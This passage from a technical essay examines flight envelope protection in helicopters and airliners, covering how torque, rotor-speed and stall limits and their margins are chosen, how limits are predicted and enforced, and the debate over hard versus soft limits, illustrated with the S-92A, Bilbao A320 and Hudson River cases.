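Torque is the twisting load that the engine puts through the gearbox and shafts. A moderate excess rarely breaks anything at once, but it can start cracks that grow over later flights, so mechanics have to inspect or replace the parts. In simulations at Sikorsky reported in *Collective Tactile Cueing*, Sahasrabudhe, Horn and colleagues (2006) allowed 100 percent of the transmission's rating continuously and 110 percent briefly, and set rotor speed limits of 97 and 103 percent. Excess gas temperature in the engine usually causes damage over minutes by slowly stretching the turbine blades.

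High airspeed causes problems on both sides of a helicopter's rotor. Suppose the blade tips move at 220 metres per second and the helicopter flies at 150 knots, or 77 metres per second. The advancing tip meets the air at 297 metres per second and the retreating tip at 143. The retreating blade needs a much larger angle to produce its share of the lift, and if the airspeed keeps rising, it stalls. The helicopter shakes, the loads rise in the pitch links (the rods that set each blade's angle), and the nose may pitch up and roll. The helicopter gains speed over many seconds, but the stall develops within a few turns of the rotor. On the advancing side, airflow close to the speed of sound adds drag and twists the blade.

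The rotor disc can also tilt too far relative to its mast. On a two-bladed rotor like the R66's, the hub can then break the mast in a fraction of a second. On a rotor with a stiffer hub, the same tilt bends the hub and mast with every revolution and uses up their fatigue life.

Load factor is lift divided by weight. A hard pull on the stick raises it within about a second, which increases the load on the blades and hub and may stall the blades. A push lowers it and creates the low-G hazard described earlier. Attitude does not damage the aircraft directly, but a level turn at 60 degrees of bank requires twice the lift of straight and level flight, and in a steep nose-down attitude the aircraft quickly gains speed as it loses height.

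Some limits depend on several quantities at once. In vortex ring state, a helicopter sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, and adding power can make it sink faster. Jeram and Prasad, in *Open Platform for Limit Display, Carefree Maneuver, and Limit Protection*, cite training manuals that list the dangerous conditions as a near-vertical descent of at least 300 feet per minute, low airspeed, and 20 to 100 percent power.

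Fatigue complicates the setting of limits because a single excursion past a fatigue limit uses up some of a part's life rather than breaking it immediately. How much life is lost depends on how far, how long and how often the limit is exceeded. Mballo, Walters and Prasad (2025), in *Load Limiting Control for Component Life Extension*, cite a finding that fatigue accounts for about 55 percent of premature failures in helicopter components.

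### Fixed numbers and moving ones

A given torque puts the same stress on a helicopter's gearbox teeth whatever the air temperature or altitude, so the gearbox's torque limit can be a single fixed number. The engine's gas temperature limit may also be fixed, but the engine reaches it at lower power in hot or thin air. The gearbox therefore often limits the helicopter on a cold day at sea level, and the engine does on a hot day in the mountains.

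Aerodynamic limits change with weight, air density and temperature. A heavy helicopter, or one in thin air, needs larger blade angles, so its retreating blade stalls at a lower airspeed. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so the advancing tip in the example above moves at 87 percent of the speed of sound at 15°C and 97 percent at −40°C.

eCFR's *Operating Limitations*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, shows how the rules for the R66's class turn this into numbers. The never-exceed speed may be at most nine-tenths of the lowest of several speeds, including the design maximum, the highest speed at which the applicant has shown freedom from flutter and excessive vibration, and the highest it has substantiated for the advancing blade tip. If the lowest of these is 150 knots, the pilot gets 135. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the same nine-tenths to the design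 maximum in the Bell 525's category.

The never-exceed speed may vary with altitude, rotor speed, temperature and weight, but with no more than two of these at a time. That is sensible if a pilot has to read the limit from a chart. A computer could easily use all four, though the pilot would then find it harder to check the limit.

The limits on rotor speed without engine power include a margin at each end. The maximum may be no more than 95 percent of the design maximum or the tested maximum, whichever is lower. The minimum may be no less than 105 percent of the design minimum or the tested minimum, whichever is higher. For example, if the lower maximum is 110 percent of normal speed and the higher minimum is 85 percent, the pilot may use speeds from about 89 to 104.5 percent. A protection system that keeps rotor speed further inside these published limits adds a second margin.

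### What the Bell 525 condition asks for

Paragraph (b) of the FAA's 2018 condition for the 525 requires the protected values, and any associated warning thresholds, to be compatible with six listed things. It gives no numbers for any of the six.

Item 1 is the helicopter's structural limits. This covers the hub, mast and blade loads described above, including loads that no cockpit instrument shows.

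Item 2, safe and controllable manoeuvring, is a reason for wider limits. A bank limit of 20 degrees would keep structural loads low, but at 120 knots it would give a turning radius of about 1,070 metres, compared with 390 metres at 45 degrees. A pilot may need the tighter turn to avoid a hillside.

Item 3 requires "margins to critical conditions". Bell must consider dynamic manoeuvring, unsteady air, and tolerances in the airframe and its systems, as built and after wear in service. These must not take a protected quantity past its nominal design limit in a way that makes the helicopter unsafe to fly. The wording seems to allow a small, harmless overshoot. Bell must also consider these effects in "any appropriate combination", but the item does not specify whether they must all reach their worst values together.

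Items 4, 5 and 6 name rotor speed, blade stall, and engine and transmission torque. These limits interact. For example, when a pilot pulls up in a descent without engine power, the rotor speeds up. Raising the collective slows it again but brings the blades closer to stall. A value that looks safe for one limit may therefore be a poor choice when the computer also has to protect another. The list does not name airspeed, bank angle or gas temperature, so the case for limiting them has to come from the broader items.

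### Working out a margin

Here is an illustrative calculation for torque, with invented figures. The design limit is 100 percent. The sensor may be wrong by 1 point, a gust may add 4, and the control system may overshoot its target by 3. If all three happen together at their worst, the protected value has to be

100 − (1 + 4 + 3) = 92 percent

If the errors are independent, they will rarely all peak at once. Engineers then commonly combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

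100 − √(1² + 4² + 3²) ≈ 95 percent

With the lower figure, the operator can carry less on every flight where torque limits lift. In the simplest theory of a hovering rotor, the weight it can lift varies with power to the two-thirds, so going from 95 to 92 percent reduces lift by about 2 percent. For a helicopter of the 525's maximum weight, 20,500 pounds, that is over 400 pounds, or roughly two passengers. With the higher figure, torque will occasionally pass 100 percent, which makes more work for whoever maintains the gearbox. If exceeding the limit had more violent consequences, such as the hub striking the mast, it would endanger the people on board.

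The 95 percent figure also depends heavily on the errors being independent. A pilot who feels the helicopter drop in a downdraught will probably pull the collective, so the gust and the overshoot may well occur together. Adding the gust and overshoot directly, and treating only the sensor error as independent, gives about 93 percent, which restores most of the margin.

The method also affects where a manufacturer should spend money. A perfect sensor would gain a full point under direct addition but only a tenth of a point under the square-root rule, where the gust dominates. Under the square-root rule, a control law that handles gusts better would therefore help far more than a better torque sensor.

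A more ambitious approach replaces the envelope's sharp edge with a graded one. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) uses large numbers of randomised simulations to estimate such an envelope in at least seven dimensions, and stores it on board. In simulation, it helped a fighter aircraft avoid loss of control. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable at the edge, so the approach does not settle the argument over who bears the consequences.

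### Limits that arrive late

A margin is of little use if the computer detects the limit too late. Suppose a pull on the collective will eventually raise torque from 70 to 115 percent, and torque approaches that final value exponentially with a time constant of half a second. It passes the 100 percent limit after about 0.55 seconds. If the computer responds only when the sensor reads 100 percent, it has to undo a command that the pilot has already given.

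Other limits have no direct sensor. Instruments are hard to fit to spinning parts, and nothing in an ordinary helicopter measures blade stall. Engineers may use a stand-in, such as a formula based on airspeed and load factor that tracks the loads caused by stall.

The right way to predict a quantity depends on how it behaves after the pilot moves a control and holds it there. Sahasrabudhe and colleagues distinguish rotor speed, which peaks before it settles, from torque, which mainly moves toward a steady value, and from altitude, which keeps changing. One option is to predict the value a fixed time ahead. Jeram and Prasad report that an earlier study predicted 0.25 to 0.46 seconds ahead. Predicting much further ahead this way is less accurate, because the pilot may change the control input in the meantime.

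Dynamic trim is the condition the aircraft will reach if the pilot holds the controls where they are, once fast motions such as pitch rate have settled but before slow ones such as airspeed have changed much. Predicting this condition removes the need to choose how far ahead to predict. In the torque example, the predicted torque is 115 percent as soon as the lever moves.

The computer then works backwards to find how far the control can go. If each inch of lever adds 10 points of torque, the pilot at 70 percent had 3 inches available. After the pull, the answer is

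(100 − 115) / 10 = −1.5 inches

so the lever has to come down by an inch and a half.

### Neural networks as limit estimators

In the late 1990s, Calise, Prasad and Horn at Georgia Tech applied this idea to the V-22, a military tiltrotor. In *Neural network based automatic limit prediction and avoidance system and method*, a patent first applied for in 1999, they set out to predict angle of attack and load factor. Their model described the aircraft's motion with eight variables. Five of them settle quickly: the pitch, roll and yaw rates, angle of attack and sideslip. Setting their rates of change to zero leaves ten equations with 17 unknowns. Sensors measure seven of the unknowns (airspeed, flight-path angle, bank angle and the positions of four controls), which leaves ten unknowns for ten equations. In principle, angle of attack and load factor can therefore be calculated from the measurements.

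The resulting function is highly nonlinear, and the team trained a neural network to approximate it. Covering every combination of seven values for each of seven inputs would have taken 823,543 training cases. By spreading the cases randomly, the team used only 3,292, all from a generic tiltrotor simulation. The network's typical (root-mean-square) errors were within 0.25 degrees for angle of attack and 0.02 g for load factor. These errors are relative to the simulation and don't include any difference between the simulation and a real V-22.

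To find the remaining control travel, the software nudged each network input slightly and noted how much the prediction changed. With several controls, it looked for the smallest combined movement that would reach the limit:

Δuᵢ = sᵢΔy / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where Δy is the distance to the limit, sᵢ the sensitivity to control i, and Δuᵢ the movement of that control. If an inch of stick adds 0.3 g, an inch of collective adds 0.1 g and 0.5 g remains, the smallest movement is 1.5 inches of stick with 0.5 inches of collective.

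The V-22 stick stiffened as this travel ran out. *Flight envelope cueing on a tilt-rotor aircraft using neural network limit prediction*, presented by Horn, Calise and colleagues in 1998, reports that pilots in a simulation could manoeuvre along the edge of the envelope without exceeding it. The team also simulated the XV-15, an experimental tiltrotor, with several limits and control axes. But according to the patent, the method needs an accurate model for every flight condition, and it misses any overshoot before a quantity settles because it predicts only the settled value.

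Sahasrabudhe and colleagues later addressed both problems. They kept a network for steady torque, corrected it with the measured torque, and added a linear model to predict peaks in torque and rotor speed. Three pilots tried the system in a simulator, including during a take-off with an engine failure, and their ratings and comments indicated a lower workload. But the pilots rarely reached the transient limits, so the trial provided little evidence about the peak predictions.

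Other researchers let the network learn in flight, which reduces the need for an accurate model beforehand. In *Limit Margin Prediction For Helicopters Using Long Term Learning Adaptive Neural Networks*, Yavrucuk and Gursoy started with a deliberately poor model of a UH-1H-type helicopter and trained the network on current measurements and 100 stored data points. This predicted load factor better than training on current measurements alone. When they introduced a new error partway through by changing the sign and size of the assumed control effect, the predictions recovered as the simulated helicopter repeated its manoeuvres. In real flight, a helicopter may need the correct limit before it has repeated a manoeuvre several times. *Online Detection and Avoidance of Helicopter TGT Limits* (2013) extended adaptive prediction to turbine gas temperature. Gursoy (2019), in *Development of a Limit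 Avoidance Framework for Active Pilot Cueing*, put load-factor prediction into a simulator for fly-by-wire helicopters.

Prasad has since moved away from both neural networks and sensitivities. Mballo and colleagues object that dividing by a sensitivity gives large errors when the sensitivity is close to zero, and that earlier methods treated each control separately. The second objection does not apply to the V-22 method, which combined the controls. Mballo and colleagues instead use a physics-based model of a Black Hawk-sized helicopter, reduced from 1,513 variables to ten. At each step, the computer searches for the control movement that would bring a pitch-link load to its limit without exceeding it.

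In a simulated pitch-up at 120 knots, the load stayed within an arbitrary limit of 350 pounds except for a slight excess at about three seconds. The helicopter reached the commanded attitude, but later than it would have without the limit. In a second manoeuvre, where the pilot commanded pitch rate, the limit removed much of the response because it was close to the load in steady flight. The prediction extended only 0.0065 seconds ahead, which is long enough for a computer to reduce a command but too short to give a pilot useful warning.

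All of these tests, from the V-22 onwards, took place in simulation. The 2018 condition for the 525 doesn't prescribe any method of prediction.

### When a tight limit may cost the aircraft

A tight torque limit can protect the gearbox but cause the loss of the helicopter if it prevents the only manoeuvre that would save it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A19A0055* describes a case in which the crew exceeded the limit. On 24 July 2019, a Sikorsky S-92A with 13 people on board was approaching an offshore platform near Nova Scotia, above a layer of fog. It lost nearly all its forward speed, sank and entered vortex ring state. As the pilot raised torque from 45 to 103 percent, the descent rate increased from 1,200 to 1,800 feet per minute. The descent began to slow about three seconds after torque reached 100 percent.

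At 70 feet, the pilot pulled the collective all the way up, and torque reached 146 percent. The helicopter stopped descending about 13 feet above the water, and nobody was hurt. A computer that limited torque to 100 or 110 percent would have prevented the pilot from using that much power.

It is hard to say whether the helicopter would then have hit the water. If it was still descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it was less than three seconds from the surface and needed an average upward acceleration of about 0.14 g to stop in time. The descent was already slowing, but that doesn't prove the existing torque would have been enough.

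The pull also nearly made the crew lose control of the aircraft. Rotor speed fell to 77 percent. If the rotor started from its usual 105 percent, it had lost nearly half its stored energy and could not have supplied that much again. The tail rotor slowed too, and the helicopter turned through 845 degrees despite full opposite pedal. Both main generators dropped out, which disabled several cockpit displays and much of the automatic flight control. Sikorsky later said that the drivetrain had probably exceeded its design limits and recommended replacing many components. The owner didn't complete the inspections, so the full damage is unknown.

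This is evidence against an absolute torque limit at the normal rating, but also for protecting rotor speed. Earlier protection against the slow, steep descent might have made the last pull unnecessary. Binet's simulated tiltrotor has such protection, based on either vertical speed or a calculated closeness to vortex ring state.

Engine rules already separate normal limits from emergency ones. After one engine fails on a suitably certified multi-engine helicopter, the eCFR allows the pilot to run the remaining engine at one emergency rating for up to 30 seconds and at a lower one for up to two minutes. The applicant must show that inspections will readily detect any damage. For transport helicopters, the eCFR also requires drive-system tests in which each 30-second run is followed by two runs of at least two minutes at the lower rating.

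The same approach would suit other limits where the main effect of exceeding them is wear. The normal limit could then be cautious and still leave the pilot a reserve that engineers had tested in advance. The software would need to time and record use of the reserve, or operators might start treating it as extra lifting capacity. The approach wouldn't suit limits that prevent flutter or contact between the rotor hub and the mast, because exceeding those may destroy the aircraft immediately.

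Deciding when to release the reserve is also harder. An engine failure is a clear signal that a computer can detect, but both of the S-92A's engines were running, so its crew could not have used ratings reserved for engine failure. Covering a case like theirs would require a way for the pilot to select the emergency limit directly.

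## How limits are enforced and who prevails when pilot and computer disagree

After choosing a limit, engineers must decide where the computer applies it between the stick and the rotor or control surface. The computer can alter the pilot's command, the response to that command, the final signal to the actuator, or the force on the pilot's hand. These methods feel different to the pilot, and usually only extra force on the hand lets the pilot exceed the limit.

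### From clipped commands to a stiffer stick

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to clip the pilot's request. If a stick can request up to 60 degrees of bank and the limit is 45, the computer treats any request above 45 as a request for 45. Below the limit the aircraft responds normally, so the pilot can predict it easily. But the last quarter of the stick's travel does nothing, and the pilot can't feel where that part begins on a plain spring-loaded stick. *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) describes a design in which the stick commands rates of pitch, roll and yaw, and the software caps them at values stored for each flight condition. Full deflection can therefore produce different roll rates at different points in a flight.

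Clipping a command also does not stop a gust from pushing the aircraft past the limit. For bank angle, the same design therefore adds an opposing roll command that depends on how much of the permitted bank the aircraft has used.

Engineers can instead change what the stick commands near the limit. Airbus does this to prevent stalls. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* that an Airbus pilot's stick normally commands a mixture of pitch rate and load factor. Past a threshold angle of attack, the stick's position commands the angle of attack itself. A centred stick then holds the threshold angle, and a stick pulled fully back gives the largest angle the system allows. All of the stick's travel therefore has an effect, and the pilot can pull fully back without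 commanding an angle beyond the limit. The drawback is that the aircraft starts responding differently to the stick when the pilot is probably busy.

An override at the actuator acts last, checking the signal about to be sent to the actuator and replacing it if it would break a limit. This catches bad commands from any source, including the autopilot and the control law itself. It can also be the least predictable method for the pilot, because the aircraft may move in a way that doesn't match any stick input. The override can upset the control law too. Many control laws accumulate error over time to remove steady offsets, and that error keeps growing while the override blocks the correction. When the override ends, the law may keep commanding the wrong direction until the accumulated error has cleared. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that existing airliner control laws contain logic to prevent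 this build-up when the elevator reaches its stop.

A flight computer can enforce a limit by making the controls harder to move, without changing the pilot's command. On the Boeing 777, the computer won't let the pilot trim the aircraft to a speed below a set minimum, so flying slower requires a continuous pull on the column, which gets heavier close to the stall. If the aircraft banks too far, the computer turns the control wheel back against the pilot. These forces are easy to interpret, but because the pilot can overcome them, the limit depends on the pilot's judgement, and a frightened pilot can pull hard enough to exceed it.

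### The barrier condition

Whichever method they choose, engineers need a rule for how fast the aircraft may approach a limit. A control barrier function supplies one. Let h be the margin that remains, positive inside the limit and negative outside it. The computer then requires

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

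For a bank limit of 45 degrees to the right, h is 45 − φ, where φ is the bank angle. If the aircraft rolls at exactly the commanded rate u, the condition becomes

u ≤ k(45 − φ)

If k is 1 per second and the pilot keeps requesting a roll rate of 20 degrees per second to the right, the computer passes the request on unchanged up to 25 degrees of bank. At 35 degrees it allows 10 degrees per second, and at 44 degrees only 1. If a gust then rolls the aircraft to 50 degrees, the permitted rate becomes −5, so the computer rolls the aircraft back at 5 degrees per second, or faster if the pilot requests it. A matching condition limits bank to the left.

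The remaining margin decays exponentially, so in still air the aircraft approaches 45 degrees without crossing it. This holds whatever the pilot does with the stick, which is why engineers like the method.

It also relies on perfect tracking, and no aircraft tracks perfectly. Suppose the roll rate follows the command with a lag of half a second. The pilot is rolling at a steady 20 degrees per second when the limit begins to take effect at 25 degrees. The computer commands a slower roll, but for a moment the aircraft keeps rolling at nearly the old rate. The margin then follows

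0.5h″ + h′ + h = 0

and the solution is h = 20e^(−t) cos t. The bank angle peaks at about 46.3 degrees, 2.4 seconds after the limit began to act. With k at 2, the pilot keeps the full roll rate up to 35 degrees, which sounds better, but the peak is then 48. In this example there is no overshoot if k times the lag is a quarter or less.

If engineers know the lag, they can allow for it. With a lag of τ seconds and a roll rate p, the aircraft will roll another τp degrees even if the command drops to zero. The computer should therefore measure the margin from φ + τp rather than from φ. At 35 degrees of bank and a roll rate of 20 degrees per second, a half-second lag gives 35 + 10 = 45 degrees, so the permitted command is already zero. This restores the guarantee for a simple lag of exactly that length, but real aircraft have several lags, including, in a helicopter, the time the rotor takes to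 tilt. Gusts can also still push the aircraft over the limit.

The same flaw appeared in flight in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a limiter called Guardrails on the X-62, a modified F-16 research aircraft, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The team clipped the load-factor command to between 0.2 and 4 g and told the pilot to pull hard. Their model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag, which can't overshoot a clipped command. The real response was more complicated, so the measured load factor exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. A wider margin or a better model could have prevented this.

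For altitude limits and for virtual fences in the sky, Guardrails blended the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, usually a level turn through 180 degrees. In their method the computer predicts how close that manoeuvre, flown from the aircraft's present state, would come to any limit. The result is a margin h that includes the room needed to escape. The command sent to the aircraft is

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

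for positive margins, where β sets how early the computer steps in. Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. If λ is 0.75, the pilot requests a roll of 20 degrees per second towards the fence and the backup manoeuvre requires 10 away from it, then the aircraft rolls away at 2.5.

The pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, and the aircraft stayed inside the altitude limits and fences in all 14 test scenarios. Shared control was less pleasant when the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum altitude, because the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as authority passed between pilot and computer. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this by taking more authority from the pilot near the limit, but chose not to. They also found that the system started to intervene rather far above the minimum altitude. Singletary heads a company that develops such software,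 but the paper reports these faults openly.

### What the FAA asks of the Bell 525

The FAA's 2018 condition for the 525 prescribes none of these methods. Paragraph (a) requires the onset of each protection to be "smooth, appropriate to the phase of flight and type of maneuver". The pilot must also still be able to change the flight path, speed or attitude satisfactorily within the approved envelope. Paragraph (c) requires the aircraft to respond to dynamic manoeuvres "within a suitable range of the parameter limits".

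The bank example shows that a smoother limit makes the aircraft respond more slowly. Without a limiter, an aircraft rolling at 20 degrees per second goes from 25 to 44 degrees of bank in just under a second. With k at 1, it takes three seconds. The onset is smooth, but a pilot turning away from a mast or a cable might reasonably call the aircraft sluggish, although it is still well inside its envelope. Raising k to 2 cuts the time to about 1.7 seconds but makes the slowing more abrupt, with more overshoot if the roll lags. The FAA gives no figure for "suitable", so Bell and the agency have to agree on one, perhaps with different values for cruise and low-level work.

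Paragraph (d) requires that the protection not create unusual or adverse flight characteristics when the weather or an unintentional pilot action has already taken the aircraft outside its envelope. Clipping alone could leave a helicopter at 50 degrees of bank until the pilot corrected it. The barrier condition brings the helicopter back, and acts harder the further outside the envelope it is. At 75 degrees of bank, it would command a roll of 30 degrees per second, which the pilot has not asked for and may be opposing, so designers would probably cap that rate.

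### When two limits conflict

Under paragraph (e), when several protections act at once, "adverse coupling or adverse priority must not result". Coupling occurs when protecting one limit drives the aircraft towards another. Priority determines which limit the computer enforces if it can't enforce both.

Some limits are easy to combine. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) converts a load-factor limit into an equivalent angle of attack, compares it with the stalling angle and enforces the smaller. Both are upper limits on the same quantity, so respecting the stricter one respects both. Singletary and colleagues similarly take the smallest of several margins. In one test, the pilot pulled hard on reaching a fence and the minimum altitude at the same time. The system let the aircraft climb away but limited the command to 4 g. The aircraft also lost speed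 rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent this.

Taking the smallest margin doesn't help if two limits need opposite movements of one control. Imagine a helicopter whose engine has failed, 9 metres above the ground and sinking at 6 metres per second. To stop exactly at the surface, it has to decelerate at

v²/2h = 36/18 = 2 metres per second squared

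This takes lift equal to 1.2 times the aircraft's weight for three seconds, so the pilot must raise the collective, which slows the rotor. Suppose the rotor is at 92 percent of normal speed, the protected minimum is 90 percent, and raising the collective enough would slow the rotor by 5 percentage points per second. A barrier condition with k = 1 allows a loss of only 2 points per second. Rotor-speed protection therefore allows less collective than ground protection requires, so no lever position satisfies both.

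At this height, avoiding a hard impact with the ground should take priority over keeping rotor speed up. Rotor speed would fall to about 77 percent, far below its limit, but by then the helicopter would have landed. At 77 percent the blades give only about 70 percent as much lift at a given angle as they did at 92 percent, so the pilot has to keep raising the collective and may reach a third limit, blade stall. If the same helicopter started at 90 metres, the same pull would stop it 81 metres up with a slow rotor and no engine, and it would very probably crash. A fixed ranking of the two limits would therefore be wrong in one case or the other. The ranking has to change smoothly with height, sink rate and the energy left in the rotor.

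Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by using another control. At a safe height, lowering the nose may gain speed that the pilot can later trade for lift. Airbus reports that it has had helicopter control laws since the early 2000s that balance vertical and forward commands against the available power, because helicopters often fly close to maximum power. If there isn't enough power to climb and accelerate together, such a law has to divide it between the two, which is also a decision about priority, although it may never look like a refusal to the pilot.

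### Hard limits and soft limits

No pilot input can exceed a hard limit, but a pilot can override a soft limit with deliberate effort. In normal operation, Airbus airliners have hard limits on angle of attack, load factor, pitch and bank. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, and Airways Magazine describes the same approach on the 787.

The two manufacturers also started from different control laws. Niedermeier and Lambregts, who worked for the German Aerospace Center and the FAA, note that the Airbus law holds the flight path and lets the speed drift unless something adjusts the thrust. This removes the aircraft's natural tendency to return to its trimmed speed, so Airbus needed protection at the edges of the envelope to show regulators equivalent safety. Boeing reproduced that tendency artificially throughout the envelope, so it depended less on firm limits. The Bell 525 is closer to Airbus, since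 its stick position doesn't reliably indicate speed either.

The argument between the two schools has changed little since David Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, put it to Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association and John Lauber of Airbus. Rogers's best point was that designers can't foresee every emergency. The Airbus limit is 2.5 g, but the structure has a 50 percent safety factor. A pilot about to hit a mountain might want to use some of that margin because, as Rogers put it, "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

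Removing the load limit can tighten a pull-up considerably. At 250 knots, an aircraft pulling up at 2.5 g begins to follow a curve with a radius of about 1,120 metres, compared with about 670 metres at 3.5 g. But the wing must be able to produce that lift. An aircraft that stalls at 130 knots in level flight needs 206 knots to reach 2.5 g and 243 knots to reach 3.5 g. Below 206 knots it would stall before it reached the 2.5 g limit, so removing that limit would gain nothing. Many pilots who need to pull up near the ground are flying slowly, and for them the limit on angle of attack matters far more.

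Lauber replied that, in that case, a pilot with hard protection can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the aircraft goes to its best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. A pilot without it has to feel for the edge of the stall, will probably stay some way short of it, and loses more height. Lauber also thought few airline pilots had the training to use anything beyond 2.5 g. Rogers proposed a button on the stick that would release an extra half g per press, up to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a real one, and that there were no data to base training for it on.

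Both sides cited the 1985 accident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot ran out of authority as it countered the uneven thrust, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about six miles. The crew pulled around 5 g during the recovery, which tore off large parts of the tail, and then landed in San Francisco. Supporters of soft limits argued that the pilots saved the aircraft by exceeding its design load. Lauber answered that the dive would never have begun on an Airbus A340, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and the aircraft would have descended to keep its speed.

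Lauber may well have been right about the start of the dive, although the claim came from the manufacturer and nobody could test it. Even if he was, Rogers's wider point about emergencies that nobody foresaw remains unanswered, and Lauber conceded that there probably were some. However, the crew's 5 g recovery doesn't prove that they needed to pull that hard. A gentler recovery might have worked and left the tail intact.

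### Two landings under protection

About 15 months after Evans's article appeared, a limit did harm in an emergency of the kind Rogers had in mind. On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 was landing at Bilbao in strong gusts. According to *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the report by Spain's accident investigators, CIAIAC, both pilots pulled back to flare, or raise the nose to soften the landing, but the angle-of-attack protection stopped the nose from rising. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down at around 1,200 feet per minute, and the nose gear collapsed. One of the 143 people on board was seriously injured, and the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair.

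The investigators named the protection as the cause, under a combination of gusts, wind shear and simultaneous stick inputs "not accounted for in the design". FlightGlobal reports that the system had detected a stalling angle of attack. Airbus later changed the software but kept the hard limit. That seems reasonable, because a soft limit might have let the pilots stall the aircraft a few metres above the ground. But this case shows that a hard limit can also block inputs that would not have made things worse.

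US Airways Flight 1549 is harder to interpret. On 15 January 2009, an A320 that had just left New York lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The captain began to pull the stick back at about 100 feet, pulled harder below 50 feet, and had it fully back for the last two seconds. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 degrees for its weight and flap setting.

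About 3.5 degrees of angle of attack remained unused while the captain held the stick at its stop. A simulation by Airbus showed that the flight control system had reduced the effect of the captain's nose-up commands below 100 feet. Some features of the protection can do this even when the angle of attack is below its maximum. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

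The NTSB was more favourable, finding that the aircraft had delivered the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that time, and that the protection had let the captain pull fully back without any risk of a stall. These findings are consistent with the unused margin only if "maximum performance" means the most that the control laws would allow at that moment, rather than the most that the wing could have produced. In its analysis of the protection, the board didn't estimate how much softer the landing would have been without the reduction.

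The aircraft's low speed had also left little energy for a flare. It descended at 12.5 feet per second on a path 3.4 degrees below the horizontal, much steeper than the half degree assumed when certifying aircraft for water landings. But when pilots later tried the landing in a simulator, only one of 12 usable attempts met the half-degree target, and in that one an Airbus test pilot approached fast and levelled off just above the water. The protection can't account for most of the difference. The NTSB did find that training told Airbus pilots nothing about these features, and recommended teaching them how the protection can weaken their pitch commands.

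Neither landing depended on false sensor readings. A later section covers the separate danger of protection that acts on bad data.

### What the accident figures can show

Airbus states that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of commercial aircraft with envelope protection. This figure compares generations of aircraft that also differ in their engines, displays, warning systems and age, and often in who flies them and where, so it doesn't isolate the effect of protection. It also isn't evidence that hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with envelope protection.

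Stalls give a more specific comparison because envelope protection is designed to prevent them. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. The strength of this evidence depends on the share of flights made by fly-by-wire aircraft, which the count doesn't include. If they had made a tenth of the flights and been no safer than other aircraft, there would have been about a 6 percent chance that none of the 27 accidents involved one. If they had made a fifth, the chance would have been about 0.2 percent. The count also mixes many kinds of operation. Soon after 2008, two fly-by-wire airliners stalled, both after sensor faults had disabled the protection.

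Stall protection has probably saved many lives, though nobody can say how many from these figures. The figures are even less useful for helicopters, because a hovering helicopter has no stall speed to stay above, and helicopters spend much more time close to the ground and to their power limits.

### Final authority

Under US law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules as far as necessary. Rogers argued from this principle that pilots should have an override, since a pilot who bears the responsibility should have the means to act on it.

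The rule mainly settles which person decides. It places the captain above the first officer and, in an emergency, allows the captain to disregard an air traffic controller. It doesn't guarantee that the aircraft can do whatever the captain wants. Mechanical controls have always had stops, and many aircraft have a stick pusher, which forces the nose down before a stall. The pilot of a hard-limited aircraft still chooses where it goes and in that sense can be the final authority.

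A hard limit, however, prevents pilots from using the emergency exception, which lets them break flight manual limits to save lives. The S-92A crew off Nova Scotia exceeded the torque limit in that kind of emergency. Under a hard limit, they could not have done so even if the rules still allowed it. Engineers would have decided years earlier, without knowing the circumstances, that no emergency justified more torque. It is difficult to see how the pilot could then be responsible for what happened at the limit. Responsibility would seem to belong to the manufacturer that set the limit and the regulator that approved it, although the rule does not mention such a transfer.

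An override switch leaves the pilot with more authority. Evans reports that the 777 has a single guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control, and that a button on the Embraer EMB-145 disables its stick pusher. Airbus had no equivalent single switch. A switch helps only if the pilot has time to realise that the computer is the problem, and neither the Bilbao crew nor the captain of Flight 1549 had more than a few seconds. It also removes protection from pilots who wrongly blame the computer.

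For the 525, the FAA's condition neither requires nor forbids a pilot override. The agency describes the protection as preventing commands that would exceed a limit, which sounds like a hard limit, but paragraph (d) covers only excursions caused by weather or made by accident, not deliberate ones. The condition also does not require every limit to be treated the same way. A hard limit that keeps the rotor hub from hitting the mast takes no useful authority from the pilot, but a pilot may have good reason to exceed a gearbox limit even if doing so ruins the gearbox.

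## How the pilot knows that a limit is near

A helicopter can run out of control margin, the travel left before the main or tail rotor actuators reach their stops, while every reading on the instrument panel is within limits. Once no travel remains in one direction, neither the pilot nor the computer can make any further correction in that direction. The pilot therefore has to track control margin as well as torque, rotor speed and the other limits discussed so far.

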